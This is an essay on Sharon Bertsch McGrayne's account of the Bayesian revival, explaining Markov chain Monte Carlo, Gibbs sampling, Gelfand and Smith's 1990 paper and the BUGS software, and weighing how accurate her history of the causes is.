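# Sharon Bertsch McGrayne on how Markov chain Monte Carlo revived Bayesian statistics

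## What does McGrayne say brought Bayes' rule back?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability based on new data. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman and amateur mathematician, worked out a first version in the 1740s, which his friend Richard Price published in 1763, after Bayes had died. Pierre-Simon Laplace discovered the idea independently in 1774 and spent decades turning it into roughly the formula that statisticians use today. For much of the twentieth century most academic statisticians thought the rule had no place in science, but during the 1990s it became one of their main tools.

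In *The Theory That Would Not Die* (2011), a book for general readers, Sharon Bertsch McGrayne says Bayes' rule came back mostly because people could finally do the calculations it required. McGrayne is a science writer whose CV lists fifteen years as a newspaper reporter, physics articles for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and earlier books on women in Nobel Prize science and on industrial chemistry. She interviewed scores of statisticians and scientists for the book and wrote it "without formulas", as the statistics magazine *Chance* put it when introducing its 2012 interview with her.

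### The rule and the quarrel over it

In modern notation the rule reads

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where H is a hypothesis, or a possible value of some unknown quantity, and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability that someone gives to H before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood: how probable the observed data would be if H were true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of H once the data are in. McGrayne's version, in *Why Bayes Rules*, a 2011 article for Scientific American, is that initial beliefs plus recent objective data equal a new and improved belief. (The "plus" is really a multiplication.)

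The National Research Council's *Fueling Innovation and Discovery* (2012) gives an example in which 10 percent of the athletes in a sport take a drug, and a test is 100 times as likely to come up positive for a user as for a non-user. The prior odds that an athlete is a user are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 9, a probability of 100/109, or 91.7 percent. Someone who thought that only 1 percent of athletes took the drug would start from odds of 1 to 99 and, from the same test result, end at 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50 percent.

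Opponents disliked that gap. Nobody disputes the algebra, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, as Zeger (2012) points out in a review of *The Theory That Would Not Die* for *Physics Today*, but people disagree about what may go into the formula. A frequentist treats probability as long-run frequency, and so would assign probabilities to measurements of the speed of light, which vary, but not to the speed itself, which is fixed. If a survey had found that 10 percent of athletes took the drug, a frequentist could accept the calculation above, because the prior would be a frequency too. A prior on whether a new medicine works usually has no such backing, so it seemed to let the scientist's opinion slip into the result. Ronald Fisher, the dominant statistician of the 1920s and 1930s and the villain of McGrayne's story, declared himself an enemy of the rule and held that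 it was "founded on an error".

One Bayesian answer, which the National Research Council mentions, is that statisticians have long known ways to choose "objective" priors that don't depend on anybody's hunch. Another is that enough data will usually outweigh the prior. If the athlete fails a second, independent test, the person who started at 10 percent moves to 99.9 percent and the person who started at 1 percent moves to 99.0 percent. Neither answer ended the argument, since data are often scarce and people can disagree about which prior counts as objective.

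### Why the sums were hard

Even a statistician with no philosophical qualms about Bayes' rule could get stuck on its denominator, P(D). This normalising constant is the likelihood times the prior, summed over every possible value of the unknown. For the drug test, the sum has two terms, one for users and one for non-users.

Some of the rule's most famous early successes required sums nearly as easy. In 1966, the US Navy searched for a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the sea off Palomares, Spain. Guszcza and Herzog, reviewing *The Theory That Would Not Die* for an actuarial magazine, describe the method used by the Navy's scientist John Craven. The searchers divide the area into cells, give each cell a probability of holding the bomb, look in the likeliest places first, and revise the probabilities whenever they find nothing. If a cell starts at 30 percent and a search would find a bomb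 there 80 percent of the time, an empty search lowers its probability to (0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or about 8 percent, and a clerk could do the arithmetic for every cell by hand.

When the unknown can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) starts its history of Bayesian computation with the integral Bayes faced. He imagined a ball resting at an unknown place on a table, and an assistant who throws more balls and reports only whether each lands to the left or right of it. Let θ be the fraction of the table to the left of the first ball, with every value equally likely beforehand. If 7 throws out of 10 land to the left, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and the integral of that expression from 0 to 1 is 7! × 3! / 11!, or 1/1320. This integral has a formula because there is only one unknown and the prior is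 very convenient.

A health service might ask a statistician to compare death rates after an operation at 18 hospitals. There are 18 unknown rates, and if the statistician also wants to learn how rates vary between hospitals, an unknown average and an unknown spread bring the total to 20. The normalising constant is then an integral over all 20 unknowns at once. Even when the constant is known, a statement about one hospital requires another integral, over the other 19 unknowns. There is usually no formula for either integral. The National Research Council contrasts this with classical statistics, which repeatedly uses a few well-studied distributions such as the bell curve. A Bayesian posterior tends to be specific to its problem and data.

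The obvious way to compute the normalising constant is to lay a grid over the possible values, calculate likelihood times prior at each point, and add up the results. With 10 grid points per unknown, 2 unknowns take 100 evaluations and 20 unknowns take 10²⁰. A machine doing a billion evaluations a second would need about 3,000 years for 20 unknowns, even on a grid this coarse. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more unknowns in the same time. Statisticians avoided the grid by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation method that draws random samples from the posterior without computing the normalising constant.

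### Her explanation, taken apart

McGrayne devotes the last part of her book, "Victory", to the revival. It has two chapters, "Eureka!" and "Rosetta Stones", and runs to about forty pages. She stated the causes most compactly later, in *The Theory That Never Died*, a 2015 article for the journal Mètode. That statement combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The emphasis on computers and on 1990 comes from the book and descriptions of it. The other wording below is from the 2015 article unless another source is named.

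McGrayne's central claim is that Bayesians had lacked the computing they needed. In the 1990s, she writes, powerful desktop computers, new computational methods and free software let them "calculate realistic problems with ease". Her own page for *The Theory That Would Not Die* instead describes off-the-shelf computer technology in the 1980s as the "game-changer". The dates matter for judging whether the machines or the methods caused the revival, because cheap desktop computers that were available for years beforehand can't have been sufficient. The National Research Council credits both and calls the method more important.

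The claim that 1990 was a turning point also comes from the book. In their retelling, Guszcza and Herzog write that the year "ushered in a remarkable reversal of fortune", and that the key insight was that MCMC could get round the intractable integrals. They don't name a paper. But in 1990 the statisticians Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published the article that showed their colleagues how to compute posteriors by simulation, so the checkable version of the claim is that this one paper was the turning point. That is a stronger claim than anything in the Mètode article, which refers only to the decade.

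McGrayne says free software then spread the method. The 2015 article names no program, but the book gives some of the credit to BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling), which builds and runs the simulation from a user's description of a model. Ease of use may also have played a part in the rule's earlier decline. Guszcza and Herzog suggest that Fisher's methods came to dominate statistics partly because he supplied recipes that people could automate. If they are right, a Bayesian revival would have needed a tool that scientists could use without being Bayesian theorists, and software is the natural candidate.

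McGrayne also says the revival was fast. After 250 years of fits and starts, she writes, the rule "was adopted almost overnight", and in a profile for the Authors Guild she calls it "an overnight sea change". "Overnight" has to refer to the profession at large, because organised Bayesians already existed. Her own article describes a hundred or so believers who held out through the Cold War, and a series of international conferences that began in Valencia in 1979 with roughly 100 people and kept outgrowing its premises. One could test the claim by checking whether Bayesian work jumped in the early 1990s or had been climbing for years.

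McGrayne says people switched to Bayes because it suddenly "worked", "not because people changed their minds about Bayes as a philosophy of science". This seems odd, because frequentists objected to the subjectivity of the prior, and computing the posterior faster doesn't make the prior any less subjective. If she is right, many statisticians must either have cared less about the objection than their textbooks implied, or have decided they could live with it once there was something to gain.

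McGrayne's book describes a case from before MCMC reached most statisticians. Adrian Raftery studied records of explosions in nineteenth-century British coal mines. Frequentist analyses had shown accident rates changing gradually, but his Bayesian analysis showed that they dropped abruptly around 1890. He published in 1986, and many sociologists, who were already fed up with conventional significance tests, followed him. The case is a better example of people adopting Bayes' rule because it was useful than of people waiting for a new simulation method.

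Lastly, McGrayne says that outsiders from computer science, physics and artificial intelligence "poured into the field" and changed its character, "depoliticizing, and secularizing it". She uses the religious word deliberately. She describes older Bayesians who remembered the moment of their conversion, and a party guest in the 1960s who told a nine-year-old boy that his Bayesian father was "a deeply deluded man". People who came from physics with a problem to solve had no part in that feud. This may explain how the practice changed while the philosophy stayed where it was, since nobody had to win an argument that the newcomers had never joined. McGrayne doesn't make that link explicitly, but her last two claims make more sense together.

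### The book as an explanation

Reviewers mostly loved the storytelling. Zeger found the book "a delightful change of pace" from technical histories and praised its treatment of Laplace. The statistician Robert Kass, in a comment that McGrayne reprints on her page, ranked it with the best historical science journalism. In Chance's *Book Reviews 25.1*, Christian Robert recalls a lunch in Paris at which she spoke of considerable support from the specialists Dennis Lindley, Persi Diaconis and Bernard Bru. Lindley was a leading Bayesian of his generation, which is relevant to the book's account of how badly the other side behaved.

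The book did less well as an explanation of the rule. Hayden (2012), reviewing *The Theory that Would Not Die* for the Mathematical Association of America, recommended it as a story but compared it to a biographical play whose subject "never comes on stage". An appendix states the theorem and works through an example about mammograms, but Hayden thought the example gave little clue why anyone had ever objected to the rule. Early printings also gave a fraction in the example as 32/10,000 instead of 32/40, an error that doesn't affect the answer and that McGrayne has since corrected. A statistically minded blogger, in an otherwise warm *Book Review*, kept waiting for her to say that Bayes' rule is a proven theorem that frequentists accept, and that they object only to its use on the parameters of a model.

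Some readers online went further, complaining that the book contains so little mathematics that only someone who already knows the subject can tell where McGrayne has simplified and by how much. That seems fair, and it is a particular problem for the chapters on the revival, because the cause she proposes there is mathematical. A reader who has never seen the integral cannot judge whether computing it was the real obstacle.

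Hayden's main frustration was that he often couldn't tell whether "Bayes" in a given passage meant the theorem itself or one of the disputed ways of using it. McGrayne's claim that Bayes suddenly worked is unclear in the same way. The Palomares search used the rule in 1966 with only a map and some arithmetic, but the comparison of 18 hospitals was out of reach until statisticians could simulate the posterior. Bayes' rule had always worked for problems like the Palomares search, so her claim about the 1990s can only be about problems like the hospital comparison.

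## How does Markov chain Monte Carlo make Bayesian calculation possible?

Suppose the statistician comparing death rates at 18 hospitals had 10,000 random draws from the posterior. Each draw is a list of 20 numbers: a death rate for every hospital, plus the average and the spread. With the draws in a table of 10,000 rows and 20 columns, the statistician could answer most questions by counting or averaging. The posterior mean for hospital 7 is roughly the average of its column. Sorting that column and removing the lowest and highest 250 values leaves a range that holds the hospital's death rate with 95 percent probability. The probability that hospital 7 is the worst of the 18 is the share of rows in which its rate is the highest.

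Mathematically, each of those answers is an integral over many unknowns. With the table, the statistician removes the other unknowns "simply by ignoring" them, as Besag, Green and colleagues (1995) write in *Bayesian Computation and Stochastic Systems*.

The Monte Carlo method replaces an integral with an average over random draws. If the draws are independent, an estimated probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of draws. For p = 0.2 and 10,000 draws, that is 0.004. This error formula doesn't depend on the number of unknowns, which is the method's great advantage over a grid. But there is no known direct way to draw from most posteriors, so Markov chain Monte Carlo uses a Markov chain to generate the draws.

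### Building a chain that settles into the posterior

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Diaconis (2009), in *The Markov Chain Monte Carlo Revolution*, states the theorem that makes such chains useful. If a chain can get from any value to any other and doesn't go round in a fixed cycle, it settles into a single distribution π. After many steps, the chance of finding the chain at a given value is close to the probability π assigns to that value, wherever the chain started. In MCMC, the statistician starts with the posterior as π and builds a chain that settles into it.

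The Metropolis algorithm, which physicists at Los Alamos published in 1953, does this with very little machinery:

1. From the current value, propose a random move. In the simplest version the proposal is symmetric: a move from a to b is as likely to come up as a move from b to a.
2. Compute the ratio π(new)/π(old).
3. Accept the move with probability min{1, π(new)/π(old)}. Otherwise stay put, and count the current value again.

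The normalising constant is the same at both values, so it cancels from the ratio. In Bayes' ball problem, the unnormalised posterior θ⁷(1 − θ)³ is 0.00222 at θ = 0.7 and 0.00168 at θ = 0.8. A chain at 0.7 therefore accepts a move to 0.8 with probability 0.00168/0.00222, or about 0.75. Dividing both numbers by the constant, 1/1320, would give the same probability.

The rule gives the right distribution because it leaves the posterior unchanged, and by the theorem no other distribution has that property. If many chains are already distributed according to the posterior, with 1,000 of them near 0.7, then about 755 are near 0.8. A chain at 0.7 is as likely to propose a move to 0.8 as a chain at 0.8 is to propose the reverse. The chains at 0.7 accept 75.5 percent of these proposals and the chains at 0.8 accept all of them, so equal numbers move each way. The same holds for every pair of values,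 so the whole distribution stays the same.

Diaconis has an example in which the normalising constant is out of the question. A psychologist from the state prison system brought coded messages to Stanford's statistics department, and a student, Marc Coram, guessed that each symbol stood for one character. There are about 40! possible keys, or 8 × 10⁴⁷. Coram scored a key by how often the pairs of neighbouring characters it produced occur in ordinary English. If all keys are equally likely beforehand, that score is proportional to the posterior. His chain proposed swapping the meanings of two symbols and accepted or refused by the Metropolis rule. On a scrambled passage of *Hamlet* the output was a mess after 100 steps and made sense after 2,000. The prison messages came out in a mixture of English, Spanish and prison slang. (Coram wanted only the best key, so he used the chain to search rather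 than to average, but the steps are the same.)

The analyst has to choose the size of the proposed moves. If they are tiny, the chain accepts nearly all of them but explores slowly, while huge moves are nearly all rejected, so the chain hardly moves. Choosing sizes can be a nuisance with 20 unknowns on different scales, and Gibbs sampling avoids having to do it.

### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling needs no proposals, because it redraws the unknowns one at a time from distributions that already take the others into account. For unknowns θ₁ to θₖ:

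1. Give every unknown a starting value.
2. Draw a new θ₁ from its distribution given the data and the current values of all the other unknowns.
3. Draw a new θ₂ in the same way, using the θ₁ just drawn.
4. Carry on to θₖ, which completes one sweep.
5. Record the values and go back to step 2.

The full conditional of an unknown is its distribution given everything else. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, treated as a function of that unknown, so factors that don't contain the unknown drop out. The result is often a standard distribution even when the whole posterior is not. The method works, according to Besag and colleagues, because replacing one value in a draw from the posterior with a fresh draw from its full conditional gives another draw from the posterior.

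Casella and George, in *Explaining the Gibbs Sampler* (1992), tried the method on a distribution they could also sample directly. They ran 500 short chains of 10 sweeps each, kept the last value from each, and got a histogram very similar to that of 500 direct draws. They also showed that the method fails when x is exponential with rate y and y is exponential with rate x. Both conditional distributions are ordinary, but no joint distribution has them, because the density they imply has an infinite total. The sampler will still run and produce numbers, but they don't converge to any distribution. The same problem can arise in Bayesian work when the prior doesn't sum to one.

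### How long is long enough?

Suppose two unknowns, x and y, each have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. Given y, x is normal with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ², and given x, y is normal with mean ρx and the same variance. The chain starts with y at 10, a value it should practically never take.

The first draw of x has expected value 10ρ, and the next draw of y has expected value 10ρ². Each further sweep multiplies the expected value of y by ρ², so after 10 sweeps it is 10ρ²⁰, whereas the correct value is 0.

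| ρ | Expected y after 10 sweeps | Sweeps until expected y is below 0.1 | Independent draws that 10,000 sweeps are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 4 | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 22 | 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 8.2 | 230 | 100 |

The early values depend on an arbitrary starting point, so users discard them, a practice known as burn-in. According to Robert and Casella's *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2011), the physicists in the 1953 paper discarded 16 steps and kept 48 to 64, which took their computer four to five hours. A burn-in of 16 sweeps would be a little short here for ρ = 0.9 and far too short for ρ = 0.99.

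The last column of the table concerns a problem that remains after burn-in. Successive values of y have a correlation of ρ², so each sweep partly repeats the one before. Averages over the chain still converge to the right answer, but more slowly than averages over independent draws. When ρ = 0.99, 10,000 sweeps estimate the mean of y only about as precisely as 100 independent draws would.

The chain is slow because a high correlation makes the posterior a narrow diagonal ridge. Gibbs sampling can move only parallel to the axes, so each move has to be small to stay on the ridge. Changing the unknowns to x + y and x − y removes the problem, because these two are independent and a sampler that used them would produce an independent draw at every sweep. The speed of a chain therefore depends on the choice of unknowns as well as on the model.

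In a real problem nobody knows the equivalent of ρ. Diaconis writes that there are "very few practical problems" for which anyone can work out how many steps are enough, and the prison cipher isn't one of them. So people look at the output to judge whether the chain has run long enough. Casella and George describe a "felt-tip pen test", in which the user plots the estimated distributions during the run and stops when the curves look the same. They warn that such checks aren't foolproof, since a chain can stay in a small part of the possible values for a long time. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a chain stuck on one of them will look settled. Starting several chains far apart will expose some of these failures, but only if one chain reaches the peak that the others missed.

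I think the method's main drawback is that the theorem guarantees the right answer eventually, but usually nobody knows how long that will take.

### What Gelfand and Smith showed

Spatial statisticians and image researchers were already using Gibbs sampling when Gelfand and Smith (1990) applied it to everyday statistical models in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*. They compared three ways to calculate a marginal density by simulation. A marginal density is the distribution of one unknown with the others averaged out, like one column of the hospital table.

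Besides Gibbs sampling, they examined substitution sampling, which extends a method by Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong. It also redraws unknowns in turn, but it uses distributions that leave out some of the other unknowns. For k unknowns, it needs k(k − 1) conditional distributions, while Gibbs sampling needs k. If only the k full conditionals are available, the two methods are equivalent. The remaining method, Donald Rubin's version of importance sampling, doesn't use a chain. The user takes one large batch of draws from a convenient stand-in distribution and weights each draw to correct for the difference between the stand-in and the posterior.

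To test the methods, Gelfand and Smith made up a data set of 22 observations with two unknown parameters and computed the right answers by conventional numerical methods. They then ran the two iterative samplers 5,000 times, with only 10 draws per cycle. By the fourth cycle, the Gibbs estimates of five cumulative probabilities were, on average, within 0.001 of the truth. Substitution sampling converged faster in the first two cycles, but by the fourth the two did equally well. Importance sampling did badly on one parameter. Even with 200 draws, it put 15 percent of the probability below a point where the true figure was 5 percent.

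That result holds only on average. A single Gibbs run of 10 draws was typically off by about 0.07 at the median of one parameter. The other test used real records of failures in ten pump systems, each with its own failure rate. After 10 cycles, the estimated curves were hardly distinguishable from the exact ones. Both problems were small and evidently had nothing like the ridge in the ρ = 0.99 example, so they show that the method can be fast but not that it usually is. Gelfand and Smith called the results preliminary and said it was still hard in practice to decide when to stop in large problems.

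They offered a method simple enough for people who had a computer but no training in numerical analysis. They supported this with six kinds of model, including regressions with mismeasured inputs and normal data with missing values. They didn't claim that sampling was more efficient than expert numerical work.

One of the six is the random effects model, a basic hierarchical model:

Y_ij = θ_i + ε_ij

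Here Y_ij might be the test score of pupil j at school i. The school's true average is θ_i, and ε_ij is the pupil's deviation from it, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_ε². The school averages are normally distributed around an overall mean μ, with variance σ_θ². Earlier Bayesians had needed what Gelfand and Smith call "subtle numerical analysis or intricate analytic approximation" to estimate the two variances.

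To run Gibbs sampling, start with θ_i. Suppose school i has J pupils with an average score of Ȳ_i. Only two factors in the posterior contain θ_i: the likelihood of the school's scores and the normal distribution around μ. Their product is proportional to

exp{−½[a(θ_i − Ȳ_i)² + b(θ_i − μ)²]}, with a = J/σ_ε² and b = 1/σ_θ².

Multiply out the squares, and the terms that contain θ_i are (a + b)θ_i² − 2(aȲ_i + bμ)θ_i. A normal distribution has exactly this form, so the full conditional is normal with

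mean = (aȲ_i + bμ)/(a + b) and variance = 1/(a + b).

The conditional mean is an average of the school's own score and the overall mean, each weighted by its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance. With 4 pupils averaging 2, an error variance of 4, a group variance of 1 and μ = 0, the precisions a and b both equal 1. The conditional mean is then (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the variance is 1/2, so the sampler draws θ_i from a normal distribution with those values. If the school had 36 pupils with the same average, a would be 9, and the mean would be 1.8 with a variance of 0.1, because the overall mean has less weight when a school has more pupils.

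Drawing μ takes the same calculation, with the current θs as the data. If the prior for μ is normal, the full conditional is normal too, and its mean is a precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the average of the θs. The pupils' scores aren't used, because they add no information about μ once the θs are fixed.

Gelfand and Smith used inverse gamma priors for the variances, which means that the precision, the reciprocal of the variance, has a gamma distribution. If the prior for 1/σ_θ² has shape c and rate d, and there are K schools, the sampler draws a gamma variable with shape c + K/2 and rate d + ½Σ(θ_i − μ)², and takes its reciprocal as the new σ_θ². If the θs are far apart, the new variance will tend to be large. The sampler draws the error variance in the same way, using the KJ squared deviations of pupils from their schools. For 18 schools, a full sweep takes 21 random draws,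 all from normal or gamma distributions.

### Handing the work to BUGS

Hospital deaths are counts, so the algebra used for the schools doesn't apply. Each hospital's full conditional is a binomial likelihood times a normal distribution. This isn't a standard distribution, so the statistician would have to program a way to draw from it. In *A language and program for complex Bayesian modelling*, Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter (1994) estimated that writing and debugging a Gibbs sampler for a moderately complex problem took from a few days to several weeks, and that changing the model could take hours more. They wrote BUGS to automate this work.

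In BUGS, the hospital comparison takes about ten lines:

```
model {
  for (i in 1:18) {
    r[i] ~ dbin(p[i], n[i])
    logit(p[i]) <- b[i]
    b[i] ~ dnorm(mu, tau)
  }
  mu ~ dnorm(0, 0.0001)
  sigma ~ dunif(0, 10)
  tau <- 1 / pow(sigma, 2)
}
```

Hospital i had r[i] deaths in n[i] operations, and b[i] is its death rate on the log-odds scale. The sign `~` means "has the distribution" and `<-` marks a plain formula. The second number in `dnorm` is a precision, so 0.0001 gives a very wide prior. The order of these lines doesn't matter because they only describe the model, with no instructions for calculating anything.

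The program turns the description into a graph, with an arrow to each quantity from the quantities that its distribution depends on, its parents. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *The BUGS project*, explain why this helps. The joint distribution of everything in the graph is the product of each quantity's distribution given its parents. To get the full conditional of one unknown, w, keep only the factors that contain it:

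p(w | everything else) ∝ p(w | parents of w) × the product of p(v | parents of v) over the children v of w.

For b[3], this leaves its normal distribution given mu and tau, and the binomial probability of the deaths at hospital 3. The terms for the other 17 hospitals drop out. For mu, it leaves the prior and the 18 values of b, but none of the death counts. Each update is a small local calculation, however large the model. BUGS treats anything that appears in the model but not in the data file as another unknown to draw, so missing data need no special treatment.

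The program then uses a few built-in rules to choose how to draw from each full conditional. It first checks for a case like the schools, where the algebra gives a known distribution. If there isn't one, it checks whether the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere, as it does for b[3]. If so, it can use adaptive rejection sampling, which bounds the log density from above with straight lines, draws from the simpler distribution defined by that bound, and rejects some draws to correct for the gap. Each rejected point adds another line, which tightens the bound. For harder cases, later versions use Metropolis steps and adjust the size of the moves until the chain accepts between 20 and 40 percent of them.

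Lunn and colleagues acknowledge that the convenience of BUGS has drawbacks. The program almost always runs slower than code written for the particular problem. Two equivalent descriptions of a model can behave very differently, as x and y did compared with x + y and x − y. BUGS also can't determine whether a model makes sense or whether the chain has converged, which is why its manual opens with the warning that "Gibbs sampling can be dangerous!"

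Nothing checks the prior either. Lunn and colleagues point out that users can easily fit a huge model to sparse data and let a casually chosen prior drive all the conclusions, which is more or less what frequentists had always feared. Their example is a gamma prior with two tiny parameters, which people put on the precision of group effects such as the hospitals' b[i]. It is generally a poor choice there. It dates from a time when its mathematical convenience mattered, and it survived because the early BUGS examples used it and beginners copied the code.

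## How accurate is her account of the revival?

McGrayne is right that Bayesian computing changed abruptly around 1990, and that most of the statisticians who took it up wanted to solve problems they had been stuck on. She is less reliable about the causes. Computers had been fast enough for some years, and outsiders had supplied many of the ideas before the revival began.

### The turning point

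Gelfand and Smith invented neither MCMC nor Gibbs sampling. The Los Alamos physicists published the Metropolis algorithm in 1953 to calculate the properties of interacting particles. Their program moved one particle at a time, so Robert and Casella see it as a primitive kind of Gibbs sampler.

In 1970 the statistician Keith Hastings turned the algorithm into a general statistical tool. The 1953 version needed symmetric proposals. Hastings let the chain propose a move from a to b with any probability q(a→b) and corrected for the imbalance. In the form that people now use, the chain accepts the move with probability

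min{1, [π(b) × q(b→a)] / [π(a) × q(a→b)]}.

If a chain at a proposes b twice as often as a chain at b proposes a, the correction halves the ratio. Hastings also updated unknowns one at a time, which Robert and Casella regard as an overlooked first appearance of the Gibbs sampler. Martin and colleagues think Hastings's paper already had all the important ingredients of later MCMC.

Julian Besag came close in 1974, when he published a theorem by John Hammersley and Peter Clifford about recovering a joint distribution from its conditional distributions, which are all that a Gibbs sampler uses. Hammersley and Clifford had held the theorem back because it required that any values possible individually also be possible together. They gave up trying to remove that condition when a graduate student found a counterexample. In 1975 Besag wrote that simulating from conditional distributions was "unlikely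 to be particularly helpful" for most problems whose values weren't binary.

Stuart and Donald Geman named Gibbs sampling in 1984, when they used it to restore blurred and noisy images. In *From EM to Data Augmentation* (2010), Tanner and Wong describe the Gemans' work as the first proposal to draw from a posterior by MCMC. Tanner and Wong's own 1987 method, data augmentation, brought iterative sampling to ordinary statistical models. It adds unobserved quantities that make a problem easier, then alternates between drawing those quantities and drawing the parameters.

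The 1987 paper had essentially the same ingredients as the 1990 one, and one of its discussants, Carl Morris, wrote out what statisticians would now call a Gibbs sampler for a hierarchical model. Robert and Casella suggest several reasons why it had less effect. The name made the method sound useful only for missing data. Tanner and Wong drew many values at every step and mentioned drawing just one as an "extreme case". They also proved convergence with functional analysis, which may have put people off. Gelfand and Smith showed that one simple procedure could handle many familiar models, and they and their colleagues soon published more applications.

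Gelfand gives his account in *A Conversation with Alan Gelfand* (Carlin and Herring, 2015). He went to Nottingham on sabbatical to use Smith's numerical integration package, Bayes 4, which could handle six or seven unknowns and was as advanced as anything available. Within days, Smith suggested that he read Tanner and Wong's 1987 paper. A few weeks later David Clayton, visiting from Leicester for the day, told them to read the Gemans' paper as well, which had appeared in an engineering journal that few statisticians read. Gelfand remembers thinking that the Gemans' method was "clearly much better suited for Bayesian inference" than for images.

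So luck played a part, and other people were close to the same idea. Gelfand mentions Michael Escobar, who devised a Gibbs sampler for his doctoral thesis without having heard of one. Somebody else would probably have written an equivalent of the 1990 paper within a few years. MCMC was invented before 1990, but that year is a good date for when mainstream statisticians learned what it could do.

### Were computers the obstacle?

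McGrayne's emphasis on computing power seems right for the early decades. The 1953 physicists ran 64 to 80 steps in four to five hours, or three to five minutes a step, so 10,000 steps would have taken three to five weeks. The hospital comparison would have run faster because it has only 20 unknowns, compared with the physicists' hundreds, but few statisticians had access to a weapons laboratory's computer.

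The years just before 1990 are harder to explain this way. Robert and Casella blame computers for part of the gap between 1953 and 1990 but think that "the pieces were all in place" by the mid-1980s. Tanner and Wong deny that slow machines explain the delay. By 1987, they point out, research universities had moved from mainframes that billed for every second to departmental machines that cost staff essentially nothing. Anyone could leave a job running overnight or over a weekend. Tanner and Wong also reject the idea that statisticians knew too little about Markov chains, since by the mid-1970s a statistics PhD normally included a course on such processes.

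The record of the Valencia meeting in June 1987 supports them. Smith told the meeting that the new workstations seemed to have removed "whatever excuses were hitherto historically available" for the lack of Bayesian software. He had in mind numerical integration, large-sample approximations, and importance sampling. At the same meeting Stuart Geman explained how to sample from a posterior with a Markov chain, but nobody in the published discussion proposed using the method for general statistical models. Geman called his Monte Carlo techniques "poor substitutes" for efficient algorithms designed for a particular job. By 1988 Smith had suitable computers and a description of the method in the proceedings he co-edited.

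Tanner and Wong instead point to the different structures of problems in physics and statistics. Physicists had used MCMC on huge numbers of identical particles that obey the same law. A typical statistical model has fewer unknowns, of different kinds, and its likelihood may be hard to compute. Tanner and Wong argue that statisticians had to add latent variables, unobserved quantities that make the remaining calculations easy, to make MCMC practical.

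One of their examples is a regression whose errors have a Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional outliers. A Metropolis sampler can sample the coefficients directly. But if the inputs are strongly correlated, the posterior is a narrow ridge, and changing one coefficient at a time is very slow. The remedy is to give observation i a hidden weight w_i and treat its error as normal with variance 1/w_i. If the weights come from a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to ν/2, the errors have a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

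The sampler then alternates between two easy steps. With the weights fixed, the model is an ordinary weighted regression, so under a normal prior the sampler can draw all the coefficients at once and make large moves along the ridge. With the coefficients fixed, each weight has a gamma distribution with mean (ν + 1)/(ν + r_i²), where r_i is the observation's distance from the fitted line. For ν = 4, a point on the line gets an average weight of 1.25, and a point 6 units away gets 0.125.

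This is a real advance, but it doesn't fully explain the delay. Gelfand and Smith's random effects model needs no artificial variables, because the school averages are already part of it. Hastings's method of updating one unknown at a time also doesn't require the unknowns to be alike. Tanner and Wong could reply that the school averages count as latent variables, since Morris had already stretched the term to cover unknown parameters. But then the delay came from statisticians not thinking to sample those parameters, which is close to the unfamiliarity that Tanner and Wong reject as an explanation. Their theory also makes their own 1987 paper a decisive step, but that paper didn't set off the revival.

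Habit probably explains much of the delay in the last few years before the revival. Gelfand recalls that people used Monte Carlo only "as a last resort", and in 1987 the Bayesian Anthony O'Hagan published a paper called "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound".

Access to computers is a good explanation of why MCMC spread so widely after 1990, and McGrayne's account holds up on this point. Robert Kass, in a 1997 review that Tanner and Wong quote, argued that MCMC became important when large numbers of researchers could run it on their desktops. But access to computers doesn't explain why Smith, who already had a workstation, took until 1989 to present the general method.

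### BUGS and the outsiders

Robert and Casella note that the BUGS software predates Gelfand and Smith's 1990 paper and grew out of the Gemans' 1984 paper and a 1987 paper by the artificial intelligence researcher Judea Pearl. BUGS therefore did not begin as an implementation of the 1990 paper's method, and at least one researcher from another field had contributed to the ideas behind it before the software existed.

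Lunn and colleagues, who include the original developers of BUGS, give a slightly different chronology. Work on the program began in 1989, when the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge hired Andrew Thomas. Gelfand and Smith were doing their research at the same time, 80 miles away in Nottingham, and "entirely independently". Work on BUGS therefore began before the 1990 publication, but not before the research behind it.

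The Cambridge group had been working on expert systems, programs meant to imitate a human specialist. Designers kept the specialist's knowledge separate from the "inference engine" that applied it, but disagreed about how to handle uncertainty. An influential group at Stanford attached "certainty factors" to rules and combined them by somewhat arbitrary principles, which one prominent statistician called "ad hoc quantitative mumbo-jumbo". Others wanted to use proper probabilities on a graph. Pearl pointed out that simulation could give approximate answers from such a graph, and David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen showed that the graph could include a model's parameters. With both ideas, a program for expert systems could also do general Bayesian statistics.

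The public had to wait for it. The team demonstrated a prototype at a Valencia meeting in April 1991, released version 0.1 in February 1993, and reached a stable version in 1995. They sent out early copies on disks and asked for a voluntary £25 or $40, so McGrayne's "free software" is close enough. But statisticians were already excited about MCMC by 1991, so a program released in 1993 can't have started the excitement. (Robert and Casella do think that the 1991 presentation helped to persuade people.)

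BUGS mattered more for the spread of the method. By 2009 its Windows version had over 30,000 registered users. Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues say in *Past, Present, and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference* that no other development was as important for mass adoption as accessible and robust software. Their view isn't surprising, since several of them develop such software, but 30,000 people probably wouldn't have written their own samplers.

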